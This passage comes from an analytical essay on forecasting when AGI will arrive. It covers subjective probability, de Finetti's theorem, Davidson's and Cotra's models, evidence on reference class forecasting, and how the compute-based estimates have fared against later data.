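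In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a weather forecast to show that a probability can't be checked the way a measurable quantity can. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's temperature can check it with a thermometer. But if the forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, no instrument can show that the true chance was 65%, because all anyone can observe is whether it rained. Spiegelhalter makes exceptions for roulette wheels, the inheritance of genes and a few other processes whose long-run frequencies are very stable. The development of AGI doesn't qualify, because it has no long-run frequency.

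### Computation that nobody will measure

The computation needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms might seem to be a fixed but unknown value, like the result of a coin toss that nobody has looked at yet. Suppose developers train the first transformative model in 2035 with 10³⁰ FLOP, using algorithms 1,000 times as efficient as those of 2020. This would seem to imply that the 2020 requirement was 10³³ FLOP.

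That conversion works only if a single number can describe 15 years of progress. The new algorithms might cut the computation needed by a factor of 100 for small models and 10,000 for large ones, or do things that the old algorithms couldn't do at any size. In Christiano's chess experiments, programs from the 1990s could hardly match those of 2015 on any amount of hardware. If the neural networks of 2020 had a similar limit, no amount of computation would have been enough.

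Cotra's definition also gives researchers two to five years to work out how to use the computation. Different teams would presumably find different methods, so the amount of computation required could vary between imagined attempts.

An upper bound can hold without an exact value below it. For example, a cloud can be less than ten kilometres wide even though its edge is too blurred for it to have an exact width. Similarly, if every reasonable way of specifying Cotra's question gives an answer below 10⁴¹ FLOP, then 10⁴¹ FLOP is an upper bound, whether or not there is a single right answer.

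### De Finetti's theorem

Davidson describes his probabilities as reasonable degrees of belief, yet when he applies Laplace's rule, he spreads his belief over possible values of p, the constant yearly chance, to represent his uncertainty about its "true value". Epoch AI's guide to the report distinguishes p from the forecast for next year, which expresses our belief about p.

The forecast doesn't need p to exist. The Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti showed why in the 1930s, starting from people whose beliefs are exchangeable, which means they consider the order of outcomes irrelevant. Such a person might think that three coin flips are as likely to come up heads-heads-tails as tails-heads-heads. The person can still learn from one flip about the next. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* gives the example of someone who draws a hundred red marbles in a row and comes to expect another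 red one.

De Finetti proved that for any exchangeable beliefs about a series that could continue indefinitely, there is exactly one set of weights μ that satisfies this formula:

P(sequence) = ∫₀¹ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dμ(θ)

h is the number of heads in the sequence, t is the number of tails, and θ is a possible chance of heads. For each θ, the formula takes the probability that independent flips with that chance would produce the sequence, then averages these probabilities with weights given by μ. The person therefore reasons exactly as if the coin had a fixed chance of heads and μ described their uncertainty about it.

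If every θ from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, for example, the probability of two heads in a row is 1/3 and the probability of three is 1/4. The probability of two heads followed by a tail is therefore 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12, and the other two orders have the same probability. After two heads, the probability of a third is 3/4, which matches Laplace's rule of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2). Someone could hold all these beliefs about heads and tails without ever thinking about an underlying chance of heads.

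Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, sketches a proof that shows where the apparent chance comes from. The proof starts with a very long series of flips containing a known number of heads. If order is irrelevant, the first few flips are like balls drawn from an urn without replacement. When the urn is huge, removing a few balls barely changes the mixture, so the draws are almost independent. The "unknown chance" is the proportion of heads in the whole series.

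De Finetti summed up his view as "probability does not exist". Costa (2026) says in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “Probability Does Not Exist”* that he was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world. The theorem doesn't prove even this narrower claim. Daniel Herrmann, who co-wrote *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, says in the discussion below it that the theorem allows for real chances and shows only that we can reason without them.

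The theorem makes Davidson's p harmless only if his trials are exchangeable. If each trial is a year, exchangeability means that a history whose only success came in 1957 must be exactly as likely as one whose only success came in 2035. Few people who know how much computers have improved would accept that. It also means that a run of failures can never raise the chance of success on the next trial, because each failure shifts weight towards lower values of θ. Anyone who thinks each year of research makes AGI more likely to arrive the next year has to reject exchangeability.

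Schwarz doubts that rational beliefs are exchangeable even for coins. If 15 flips have alternated perfectly between heads and tails, we expect the pattern to continue, but we wouldn't expect this if the same number of heads and tails had come in a jumbled order. He suggests that people treat flips as exchangeable anyway because it saves so much memory. Fifty flips have about 1.1 quadrillion possible sequences, far too many to store a credence for each. A beta distribution over the unknown chance needs only two numbers, and each new flip increases one of them by 1.

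Davidson's rule is a beta distribution, and his virtual observations determine its two parameters. On Schwarz's account, we can think of p as a convenient way to store beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

### Davidson's model without the trials

Davidson has another defence, in a long appendix, that works even if the trials aren't exchangeable. He drops p and the trials altogether and asks how probable it was in 1956 that AGI would first arrive in year n of the effort. With one virtual success, the answer is approximately:

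P(n) ≈ β / (β + n)²

Here β is the number of virtual failures, which is 299 if the first-trial probability is 1/300. The curve starts at about 0.33% for the first year and falls to 0.23% by the 65th and to a quarter of its starting height after about 300 years. The years from 2021 to 2036 contain about 3.5% of the total probability. Dividing that by the chance of getting through the first 64 years without AGI, about 82%, gives the same 4.2% as before.

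Davidson admits that without the trials there is no particular reason to choose this curve, so he tried others. If the yearly chance stays at 1/300 despite repeated failures, the forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.2%. If it stays at 1/100, the forecast rises from 8.9% to 15%. He rejected a constant chance because after 10,000 years of failure, nobody should still think AGI is as likely each year as it seemed at the start. He also rejected the bell curve because it would make people more confident of success in the coming year as the failures continued.

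His claim that other reasonable curves would change the answer by less than a factor of two applies only to curves built on the same assumptions about how hard AGI seemed at the start and how much to learn from failure. The exception would be a curve based on the belief that 2020 to 2036 was unusually promising or unpromising, and he didn't think anyone in 1956 could have justified that belief.

This seems a good answer to the complaint that AI research is not a series of identical trials. It also means that Davidson's bracket for the first-trial probability, 1/1000 to 1/100, covers the opinions he thinks someone could reasonably have held in 1956, not a hidden property of AI research that better data would eventually reveal. Different curves based on the same opinions will give similar forecasts even if the opinions are badly wrong.

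### What a bound on belief is a bound on

People do have credences, and *The subjective theory*, a textbook chapter, describes de Finetti's way of measuring them. Someone names a price for a bet that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2036, without knowing whether they will have to buy or sell the bet at that price. They risk overpaying if the price is too high and selling at a loss if it is too low, so their best policy is to name what they think the bet is worth. A price of $8 shows a credence of about 8%.

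The same bets put some limits on belief. Suppose a person would pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if AGI arrives by 2036, and $50 for a bet that returns $100 if it doesn't. They would spend $110 to get back $100. De Finetti required people to avoid combinations of bets that lose money whatever happens, so their credences must obey the laws of probability. But credences of 1% for AGI by 2036 and 99% against it meet this requirement just as well as 50% for each.

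Karnofsky's ranges are much narrower than these laws require. His floor of 25% for 2060 is a claim about which credences make sense given the evidence. On de Finetti's view, a lower credence could be coherent, so the floor mainly reflects Karnofsky's own judgment. Schwarz considers a different view, in which objective standards determine the right beliefs to start from. If such standards exist, there is a fact about whether 20% is too low, although nobody has shown how to derive it.

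Even on de Finetti's view, some credences serve people better than others. He used to have his students name prices for bets on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter, who knew more about football than anyone else, nearly always did best.

### Does AGI have one arrival date?

Even the date, which looks the most like the distance to a star of the four targets, depends on how AGI is defined. Two people could have complete information about every AI system and still disagree about when AGI arrived. Davidson requires AGI to cost no more than a person doing the same work, whereas Muehlhauser would allow it to cost 10,000 times as much. If the cost of running such a system halved every year, it would take about 13 years to fall from Muehlhauser's limit to Davidson's.

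A definition can also be vague about which tasks count. One reader of Epoch AI's guide would accept a yes-or-no model of AGI only if they set aside the possibility that a system might have "some degree of AGI-ness". Davidson's central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. If that is right, people who draw the line at different points in between might disagree by a year or two about when AGI arrives, and a slower takeoff would widen the gap.

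Davidson asked whether his framework would make the same forecast for a chess grandmaster program or a superintelligence. It could give different answers only if he chose different inputs, and he acknowledged that small changes in the milestone might not change his judgements. The same 8% could therefore apply to several events that happen years apart.

Forecasters sometimes replace the vague event with a definite one. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, they predicted when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the superforecasters' median probability was 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. Putting the same group's forecasts of spending and prices into Cotra's model gave a similar figure for 2050 but only 61% for 2100. The two methods differ in more than their definitions, so we can't attribute the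 whole gap in 2100 to wording. Bostrom's statement would have an exact date, but someone else might date AGI's arrival much earlier or later.

A vague definition of AGI is less of a problem for a bracket than for a single date. Suppose the loosest reasonable definition puts AGI in 2035 and the strictest in 2045. "Between 2030 and 2050" is then true on every reasonable definition, while whether "by 2040" is true depends on the definition.

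The date also depends on what people decide to do. An AI company might delay training its next model for a few weeks to make it safer. That may hardly matter if its rivals carry on, but governments could impose a much longer pause on the whole industry, or pay to speed up development.

Philosophers disagree about whether there are already facts about future events that depend on choices nobody has made. If there aren't, AGI has no arrival date yet. Even if there are, the date is a poor target for a forecaster whose audience can change it. A government that took a forecast of 2032 seriously might introduce a pause that made the forecast wrong. Separate brackets for continued growth and for a long pause would avoid this problem, because each would be conditional on what people do. AGI may also never arrive, leaving no date to bracket.

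### Is the truth in the middle?

If both ends of a bracket are sound and limit the same quantity, the value of that quantity must lie between them. Forecasters are rarely certain of either end. Someone who sees a 5% chance that the value is below the floor and a 15% chance that it is above the ceiling should be 80% confident that it lies within the bracket. They can't infer from these figures whether the value is near the middle.

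People often choose the middle anyway, and a respectable result about averaging seems to support them. In *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, Larrick and Soll (2006) use "bracketing" to mean that two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. They point out that when this happens, the average of the two estimates must be closer to the truth than the estimates are on average. Suppose one forecaster predicts AGI in 2030, another predicts 2060, and it arrives in 2040. Their errors are 10 and 20 years, an average of 15, but the average of their forecasts is 2045, which is off by only five.

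If they had predicted 2050 and 2060, their errors would still average 15 years, and their combined forecast of 2055 would also be off by 15 years. Averaging helps in the first case because one forecast is too early and the other too late, so the errors partly cancel. In experiments, Larrick and Soll found that people often fail to see this and expect the average to be no more accurate than a typical judge.

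The average of two forecasts isn't always more accurate than the better one. If AGI arrives in 2032, the forecast of 2030 is wrong by two years and the average, 2045, is wrong by 13. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that all the forecasters share. Yaniv (2012) treats an estimate as the truth plus a random error and a constant bias. Random errors tend to cancel, but if both forecasts are ten years too late for the same reason, their average will also be ten years too late.

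This account doesn't fit the two ends of Cotra's bracket, which aren't two judges' noisy estimates of one quantity. The lifetime and evolution anchors, with medians of 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, are rival hypotheses that start from different biological facts. There are at least three ways to combine them with equal weight, and each leads to a different forecast in the rough version of Cotra's model, if we ignore the spread around each median:

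| Method | Computation required | When developers could afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Average on an ordinary scale | 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP | Around 2100 |
| Average on a logarithmic scale | 10³⁴·⁵, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | Around 2047 |
| Mixture of the two hypotheses | 50% chance of 10²⁸, 50% chance of 10⁴¹ | 50% chance by about 2027, then no change until around 2100 |

On an ordinary scale, the smaller number has almost no effect on the average. A logarithmic scale treats each factor of ten as an equal step, which makes more sense when we are unsure of the order of magnitude. Suppose the true requirement is 10³⁴. The two anchors are then off by six and seven orders of magnitude, but their midpoint on the logarithmic scale is off by only half an order of magnitude. Averaging on the ordinary scale also reduces the error, as Larrick and Soll's result guarantees, but only by about one part in five million.

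The logarithmic midpoint, 10³⁴·⁵ FLOP, happens to match the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. She derived that median from the compute needed to train a brain-sized network, so the figure has some independent support. The midpoint alone would have given no reason to expect that much compute to be enough.

A mixture keeps the hypotheses separate, so it gives no probability to values between them unless one of the hypotheses does. Its median can be very unstable. If the weight on 10²⁸ rises from 49% to 51%, the median requirement falls by 13 orders of magnitude. Mixtures can also include the possibility that AGI will never arrive, which has no midpoint with a date such as 2040. Davidson's final forecast includes this possibility.

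Davidson uses a button to show how a mixture differs from an intermediate value. Someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the button can't make a sound and a 50% chance that it works, in which case each press has a 50% chance of making a sound. The first press therefore has a 25% chance of making one. If the chance really were 25% on every press, the probability of hearing something in three presses would be 58%. The right answer is about 44%, because a working button has an 87.5% chance of making a sound in three presses, and there is only a 50% chance that the button works. After one silent press, the probability that the button can't make a sound should rise from a half to two thirds.

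A reasonable combined credence can even lie outside the range of the individual credences. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 1% chance of arriving by some date at first. Each then finds an independent piece of evidence that raises the figure to 10%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 11, so someone who knows about both should multiply the original odds of 1 to 99 by 121. That gives a probability of 55%, far above either forecaster's. If both had used the same evidence, the combined figure would stay at 10%.

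### Reporting a range without a point

A mixture still produces a single probability for each date. Some philosophers and statisticians prefer imprecise probability, which represents a person's opinion as a set of probabilities. One attraction is that it distinguishes ignorance from balanced evidence. For example, someone might give heads a probability of exactly 50% for a coin they have tested thousands of times, but the whole range from 20% to 80% for a bent coin they have never seen.

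The range can naturally be read as a pair of betting prices. *The subjective theory* notes that dealers in shares quote one price for buying and another for selling. Similarly, a person with an imprecise credence of 10% to 50% in transformative AI by 2036 would pay up to $10 for a bet that returns $100 if it arrives by then, and would sell that bet for $50 or more. At prices in between, they needn't do either. De Finetti knew that real beliefs are seldom exact, but he thought exact numbers were a useful fiction because they make the mathematics easier and we can remember that the results are approximate.

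Evidence can narrow such a range. With one virtual success and first-trial probabilities from 1/1000 to 1/100, the chance in 1956 of AGI within 16 years ranges from 1.6% to 13.9%. Updating each probability on 64 years without AGI gives a range of 1.5% to 8.9% for the following 16 years. The calculation doesn't favour any point inside the range. Davidson went further and weighted different versions of his model, which gave him a single estimate of 8%.

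Karnofsky's ranges cover other people's credences, and he has a single credence of his own for each date. The ranges are therefore not imprecise probabilities, though they look like them. Someone with an imprecise credence would hold the whole range as their own opinion and might refuse to name a best guess.

The main objection is that such a person may not know what to do. The philosopher Adam Elga made this objection in 2010 using a pair of bets. In a version about AI, the first bet costs $40 and pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2036, and the second costs $55 and pays $100 if it doesn't. Someone whose credence in its arrival runs from 10% to 50% could refuse the first because the chance of winning might be only 10%, and the second because the chance of winning might be only 50%. Yet together the bets cost $95 and are certain to pay $100. Anyone with a single credence would accept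 at least one of them, since the first is a good bet above 40% and the second is a good bet below 45%.

Defenders can reply that a sensible person would plan ahead and take both. That works if the person knows both bets are coming, but decisions that depend on AI timelines seldom come in such pairs. Suppose a government should pay for an expensive safety programme only if the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is above 20%. A range of 10% to 50% doesn't settle whether to pay. Officials might follow a cautious rule and prepare for the highest probability in the range, or follow another rule and use the middle. Whichever rule they adopt, they will spend the money or save it as if they had judged the chance to be above or below 20%.

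## How accurate is forecasting by analogy where the outcome is known?

Nobody can check the accuracy of an AGI forecast yet. But people have also used analogies to forecast strikes, film revenues and the cost of railways, and researchers can check how often the method worked there.

### Strikes, takeovers and a disputed dam

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004; final version 2007), Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict the outcomes of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised conflicts that experts might recognise, and threw out the answers of anyone who recognised one anyway. Experts chose from three to six possible outcomes, so guessing would have been right 28% of the time.

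Experts who used their unaided judgement were right 32% of the time. Others used a procedure called structured analogies, in which they listed similar past conflicts, rated each from 0 to 10 for its similarity to the new one, and noted which of the new conflict's possible outcomes was closest to how each had ended. Green and Armstrong took the outcome noted for each expert's highest-rated conflict as that expert's forecast, and 46% of these forecasts were right. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where unaided experts were right 73% of the time and experts using analogies 57%.

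Experts who thought of a single analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who thought of two or more. A longer list may contain a better match, or people who can produce a longer list may know more about that kind of conflict. The study can't separate these explanations, because the number of analogies depended on the expert. Averaging can't explain the difference, because the rule normally used only the closest analogy. Accuracy was highest (60%) among experts who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, but they made only 23 forecasts. Experts with more years as conflict specialists were no more accurate.

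The experts also made their own predictions after listing their analogies, and 42% of those were right. In 22 cases, an expert's prediction differed from the one the analogies implied. The experts were right in 25% of these cases, and the mechanical rule would have been right in 45%.

Green and Armstrong then tried four ways of pooling all 210 analogies instead of using only each expert's closest one. The pooled forecasts were right 39% or 40% of the time, six or seven percentage points less often than forecasts from the closest analogies. This is weak evidence against pooling because the study covered only eight conflicts.

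### Film revenues and other sales

Pooling worked better for films. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, tested a method that weights past cases by their similarity to the new one:

forecast = sum of (similarity × revenue) ÷ sum of similarities

Suppose three earlier films earned $100 million, $40 million and $20 million, and people rate their similarity to a new film at 6, 3 and 1. The forecast is (600 + 120 + 20) ÷ 10, or $74 million, whereas a plain average would give $53 million.

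In the study described in *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013), ordinary filmgoers read a short summary of each new film's plot and stars, then judged how similar it was to earlier releases. Across 19 films, the resulting forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those based on expert opinion and standard regression. They identified low-earning films especially well.

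In the McKinsey interview *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo recalled using about 40 earlier films and getting an average error of 25% after adding the similarity ratings to a regression. A studio head had told him that the studio's own average error was 100%. But the studio head's examples were films forecast to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million, which is an error of only 50% of the forecast. The improvement over the studio's methods was therefore probably smaller than the 75% Lovallo gave.

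Pooling may suit films because revenue is an amount. If the estimate from one earlier film is too high and the estimate from another is too low, the errors partly cancel. A strike and a settlement have no such midpoint. The film researchers also chose a common set of cases, while the conflict experts each had to remember their own.

Results for other products are less encouraging. Green and Armstrong cite a 1993 test in which McIntyre, Achabal and Miller forecast sales during promotions from similar cases. For the two products tested, the forecasts were no more accurate than an expert buyer's. The method could still help a shop that has no expert buyer, but a test of two products is weak evidence either way.

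Some of the evidence business writers offer doesn't test accuracy. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a private-equity team that expected a return of about 50% on an investment, then found that this was more than double the return on the most similar investments. The comparison shows that the team was unusually hopeful, but not which figure was closer to the actual return. Lovallo and colleagues do report a private-equity study in which a reference class beat a few familiar analogies.

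The same article suggests that the music company EMI would have seen the risk of entering the medical scanner market if it had used a reference class. EMI entered the market in the 1970s and later left after making losses. But anyone choosing the class today already knows that EMI failed, which could influence their choice.

Forecasting by analogy can also require many more cases than most people would consult. *Forecasting earnings using k nearest neighbors* predicts a company's earnings from those of companies with similar recent earnings. In the 1979 to 1995 data used to tune the method, the error was smallest with 90 matches and two years of each company's history.

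### The cost of roads and railways

Bent Flyvbjerg's reference class forecasts of construction costs are the most thoroughly tested. A planner collects the cost overruns of similar finished projects, ranks them, and decides how much risk of overspending to accept. The UK government's *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) gives a median overrun of 19% for 355 rail projects, and 80% of them overran by no more than 60%. For a railway with a basic estimate of £1 billion, a budget of £1.19 billion should be enough half the time, and £1.6 billion four times in five.

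Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after that date and finished before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in an earlier Treasury study of 50 projects.

Some of that improvement may come from how the projects were compared. The earlier projects were not all in transport, and Park's sample leaves out projects that governments cancelled. The method also adds money to the budget, so a project can cost what it would have cost without the method and no longer count as an overrun. This is useful to a finance ministry, but it doesn't make construction cheaper. Park also notes the objection that people are more likely to spend a generous contingency because it is there.

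Nor did correcting the average make individual projects predictable. The 39 projects finished anywhere from 58% under budget to 176% over.

*Synergies strategies for cost contingency* found a similar pattern in 33 projects in Hong Kong. Reference class forecasts set at the 70% level had an average error of −1.25%, compared with −17.16% for the usual risk analysis. But the reference class forecasts were more accurate for only 18 of the 33 projects. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the average, so a method can have an average error near zero across a whole programme and still be little better than the alternative for a single project.

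The British report reviews other tests of the method. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that it beat two standard alternatives on a set of 56 construction projects, and that it forecast costs best when all the cases came from the same company. Among 420 building projects in Turkey, it was the most accurate method before the design was finished, but simple regression did better afterwards. Researchers who tried it on 65 projects at a chemical company concluded that it suits only large projects that fall into uniform groups. In Saudi Arabia, a model based on the causes of past overruns did better than the method.

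The consultancy that wrote the review holds Flyvbjerg's database and so has a stake in the method, which makes the unfavourable results more persuasive. The Turkish result makes sense because past cases are most useful when planners know little about the new project, and less useful once they have a detailed design to cost.

*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* goes further and argues that reference class forecasting doesn't improve accuracy at all. Its evidence is one Danish railway-signalling project, with a budget of 23.6 billion kroner, that missed its objectives even though planners had used the method. One failure can't settle the question, because even a budget correctly set to have an 80% chance of being enough will be too small one time in five.

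### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting tournaments cover a much wider range of questions. From 2011 to 2015, the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran one in which five teams gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as a deadly clash in the South China Sea. Most questions had an answer within a year. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament.

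*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a test in which the project gave randomly chosen volunteers about an hour of training. The training covered comparison classes (another name for reference classes), averaging, statistical models and common biases. The trained volunteers were more accurate than the others in all four years. This is good evidence that the training worked, but it doesn't show which part mattered.

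The team therefore asked trained volunteers, whenever they explained a forecast, to label the principles they had used. Using comparison classes was the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy. But volunteers chose when to use a comparison class, and questions with an obvious one may be easier to forecast.

Tetlock's earlier tournament (1987 to 2003) is sometimes cited for the same purpose. Simple extrapolations of existing trends beat all its human experts. In 2019, Kokotajlo counted this as strong evidence for the outside view. By the standard he later set in *Taboo "Outside View"*, the result supports extrapolating trends but provides little evidence about choosing similar cases.

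Tetlock recommends starting from the outside view and then adjusting for the details of the case. Kokotajlo thought this was probably good advice for AI too, because people who did well on one kind of political question tended to do well on others. He also pointed out that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so at five, ten or twenty. The tournament therefore gives no direct evidence about forecasts that look as far ahead as most AI timelines do.

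### How AI timelines compare

Forecasting by analogy has worked best in fields with many similar cases, a clear outcome, and results that arrive in time to improve later forecasts. AI timelines meet none of these conditions well.

| Forecast | Past cases | How people judge the outcome | When they find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A film's revenue | About 40 films | Box-office takings | After its release |
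| The cost of a road | 977 roads | Final accounts | When the road opens |
| A political event | Depends on the question | Whether it happened | Usually within a year |
| AGI by 2036 | 11 ambitious technologies, all successes | By a disputed definition | As late as 2036 |

According to the British report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough to draw useful conclusions, though any data is better than none. Davidson used 11 ambitious technologies, Hanson used three speed-ups between growth modes, and the anchors at the two ends of Cotra's bracket each rest on a single natural example.

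Conflicts are closer to AI in this respect, since many experts could think of only one analogy and no two disputes are quite alike. Structured analogies still improved on unaided judgement there. If the alternative for AI is an unsupported guess, even a few loose comparisons may be worth making. But the conflict forecasts were wrong more often than right, even though the experts had only a short list of outcomes to choose from. A forecaster of AGI has to choose among dates spread over a century or more.

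Clear outcomes matter because a forecaster can't learn from a result that people dispute. Even for the conflicts, Green and Armstrong needed five people who knew the outcomes to decide which option fitted best. With AGI, people would disagree about whether it had happened at all.

It can take years to learn whether the budget for a road was accurate, but hundreds of other roads open in the meantime. A transport department can therefore notice that its budgets are too low and raise the next one. A government that expects AGI on the wrong date may not get a second chance to prepare for it.

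### How often a range contains the outcome

A forecast can have an accurate central estimate but a bad range. Suppose someone predicts an event for 2040, with a 90% chance that it happens between 2039 and 2041, and it happens in 2042. The central estimate was off by only two years, but the range did not include the outcome. A forecaster's coverage is the share of their ranges that contain the outcome, which should be about nine in ten for 90% ranges.

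Good coverage alone doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, because anyone can get it by making the ranges very wide. Green and Armstrong mention an experiment by Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) in which people estimated when they would finish a computer assignment. Those who had first thought about similar tasks were twice as likely to finish by their own estimate. Their estimates were less optimistic, but an even later estimate, such as "next year", would have scored better on this measure.

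Kahneman tells a story, retold by Green and Armstrong, that shows how badly a range can miss. Members of a team writing a school curriculum guessed that their proposal would take 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The project took eight years. The story is memorable partly because the comparison turned out so well, so it is weak evidence.

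Construction budgets are better evidence because each one is a range with no lower limit. The planner gives a probability that the cost will be at or below a certain amount. Park compared the 39 British projects with 68 American ones, whose planners had used simulations instead of reference classes.

| Budgets | Intended share within budget | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| British, from reference classes | 50% | 62% |
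| American, from simulations | 70% | 53% |

Luck could explain the British result. If each budget had an even chance of being enough, at least 24 of the 39 projects would come in within budget about 10% of the time. Luck is a poor explanation for the American result, because if the true rate were 70%, a share as low as 53% would occur less than 1% of the time. The American planners were too confident, and using past cases seems to have kept the British planners from making the same mistake. But these budgets were for fully designed projects of a familiar kind.

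A small set of cases produces a range with poor coverage even under ideal conditions. Suppose a forecaster has n past cases and uses the lowest and highest as the ends of a range. If the next case is exchangeable with the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the order, and it falls outside the range only if it is the new lowest or the new highest. The chance that it falls inside is:

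(n − 1) / (n + 1)

A 90% range therefore needs 19 cases. The six production surges that Denain and Rivière collected for their robot forecast would give a 71% range, and Hanson's three speed-ups only a 50% range. These percentages are too high, because the surges aren't independent and AI isn't exchangeable with farming. Someone who uses so few cases should make the range wider than the span of the cases, but can't tell from them how much wider.

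It also takes many forecasts to find out whether someone's ranges are too narrow. If a person's 90% ranges contain the outcome only 70% of the time, there is still about a 15% chance that at least nine of their next ten ranges will contain it.

Long-range technology forecasts are especially hard to check in this way. Many older ones gave a single date, or just predicted that something would happen, without stating a probability, so they have no coverage to measure. There seems to be no good estimate of how often 90% ranges for technologies decades away contain the outcome. A forecaster can get some feedback sooner by giving ranges for nearer events, such as the price of computing in two years, and widening the long-range ones if too many of the short-range ones miss. This would reveal a habit of overconfidence, but it wouldn't show whether brains or factories were the right cases to compare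 with AI.

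## How have the brackets for AI held up so far?

The oldest forecasts based on the brain have had nearly forty years to succeed or fail. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He projected that if computers kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

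Yudkowsky counted Moravec's forecast as a failed prediction of human-level AI by 2010. In the discussion of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano called that a misreading, because Moravec's 2010 date was for hardware. He took Moravec to expect AI to transform the world between 2010 and 2030. Kokotajlo looked through Moravec's book again and thought it predicted that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

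One reader of the essay said that hardware crossed Moravec's threshold in 2008. Human-level AI did not follow, so matching his estimate of the brain's speed was not enough. Another reader replied that Moravec, at least in his later work, had thought serious research could begin once hardware was fast enough, and had not said how long that research would take. His threshold also covers only running a mind, not training one. At 10¹³ operations a second, the 32-year upbringing in Cotra's estimate comes to 10²² operations, and OpenAI used about ten times that many to train GPT-3.

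By 1999 Moravec had moved his date to about 2040. Around the same time, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used similar comparisons to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Nobody can check those dates yet, but they are closer to what many forecasters now expect than Cotra's 2050. If they turn out to be right, it will be partly by luck, because a comparison of running speeds leaves out the computation needed for training.

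### What Cotra got wrong

Cotra's median can't be scored yet either, but several of her inputs can. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who checked Davidson's takeoff model against data that Epoch AI had gathered since 2020. Most of Crox's corrections apply to Cotra's model too.

Both models were fairly accurate about spending and the price of computation. They left out the length of training runs, which developers have also increased. Together, these three factors raised the raw computation used in the largest runs about 3.6-fold a year. The serious error was in algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow about 1.3-fold a year. It grew about threefold, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold she and Davidson had expected. Their forecast happens to equal the measured growth in raw computation.

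Cotra had relied mainly on the image-recognition study, which measured how little computing power newer programs needed to match one from 2012. Later research found that the measured pace of such efficiency gains can differ by a factor of ten between tasks, because progress is slower where researchers have already made the easy improvements. Matching a 2012 program was an easier task than improving the most advanced models. Cotra had also assumed a slower pace than the study measured, warning readers that this was a judgement call, and the adjustment turned out to be in the wrong direction.

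She also limited how much algorithms could improve this century, to a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. Efficiency that triples every year grows a hundredfold in just over four years, so if the measured rate applies to transformative models, algorithms had reached that limit by 2025.

The threefold figure is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplying the two gives a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is well below threefold, but slightly faster than the image-recognition study's rate before Cotra lowered it (44-fold in seven years). Patel and Han tested only the first stage of training, and their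 largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 used, so they may have missed improvements that matter most for the largest models.

### The same anchors at a faster pace

A simplified calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Start with 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and let effective compute grow at a constant rate, with no ceiling on spending and no limit on algorithms:

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Year reached at 3.6-fold growth | Year reached at 10.7-fold growth |
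|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

The anchors are the same in both columns, but the bracket shrinks from 23 years to under 13, and its far end moves 15 years earlier. Algorithms account for most of the change. Correcting only their growth rate moves the medium-horizon date from 2041 to 2032, while correcting only the growth in raw computation moves it to 2037.

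When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's full model, the model's date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. With Davidson's requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, the date from the simplified calculation moves from 2043 to 2033. The exact match at the old rate is partly luck, because the simplified calculation leaves out both the help AI gives researchers and the eventual slowdown in spending.

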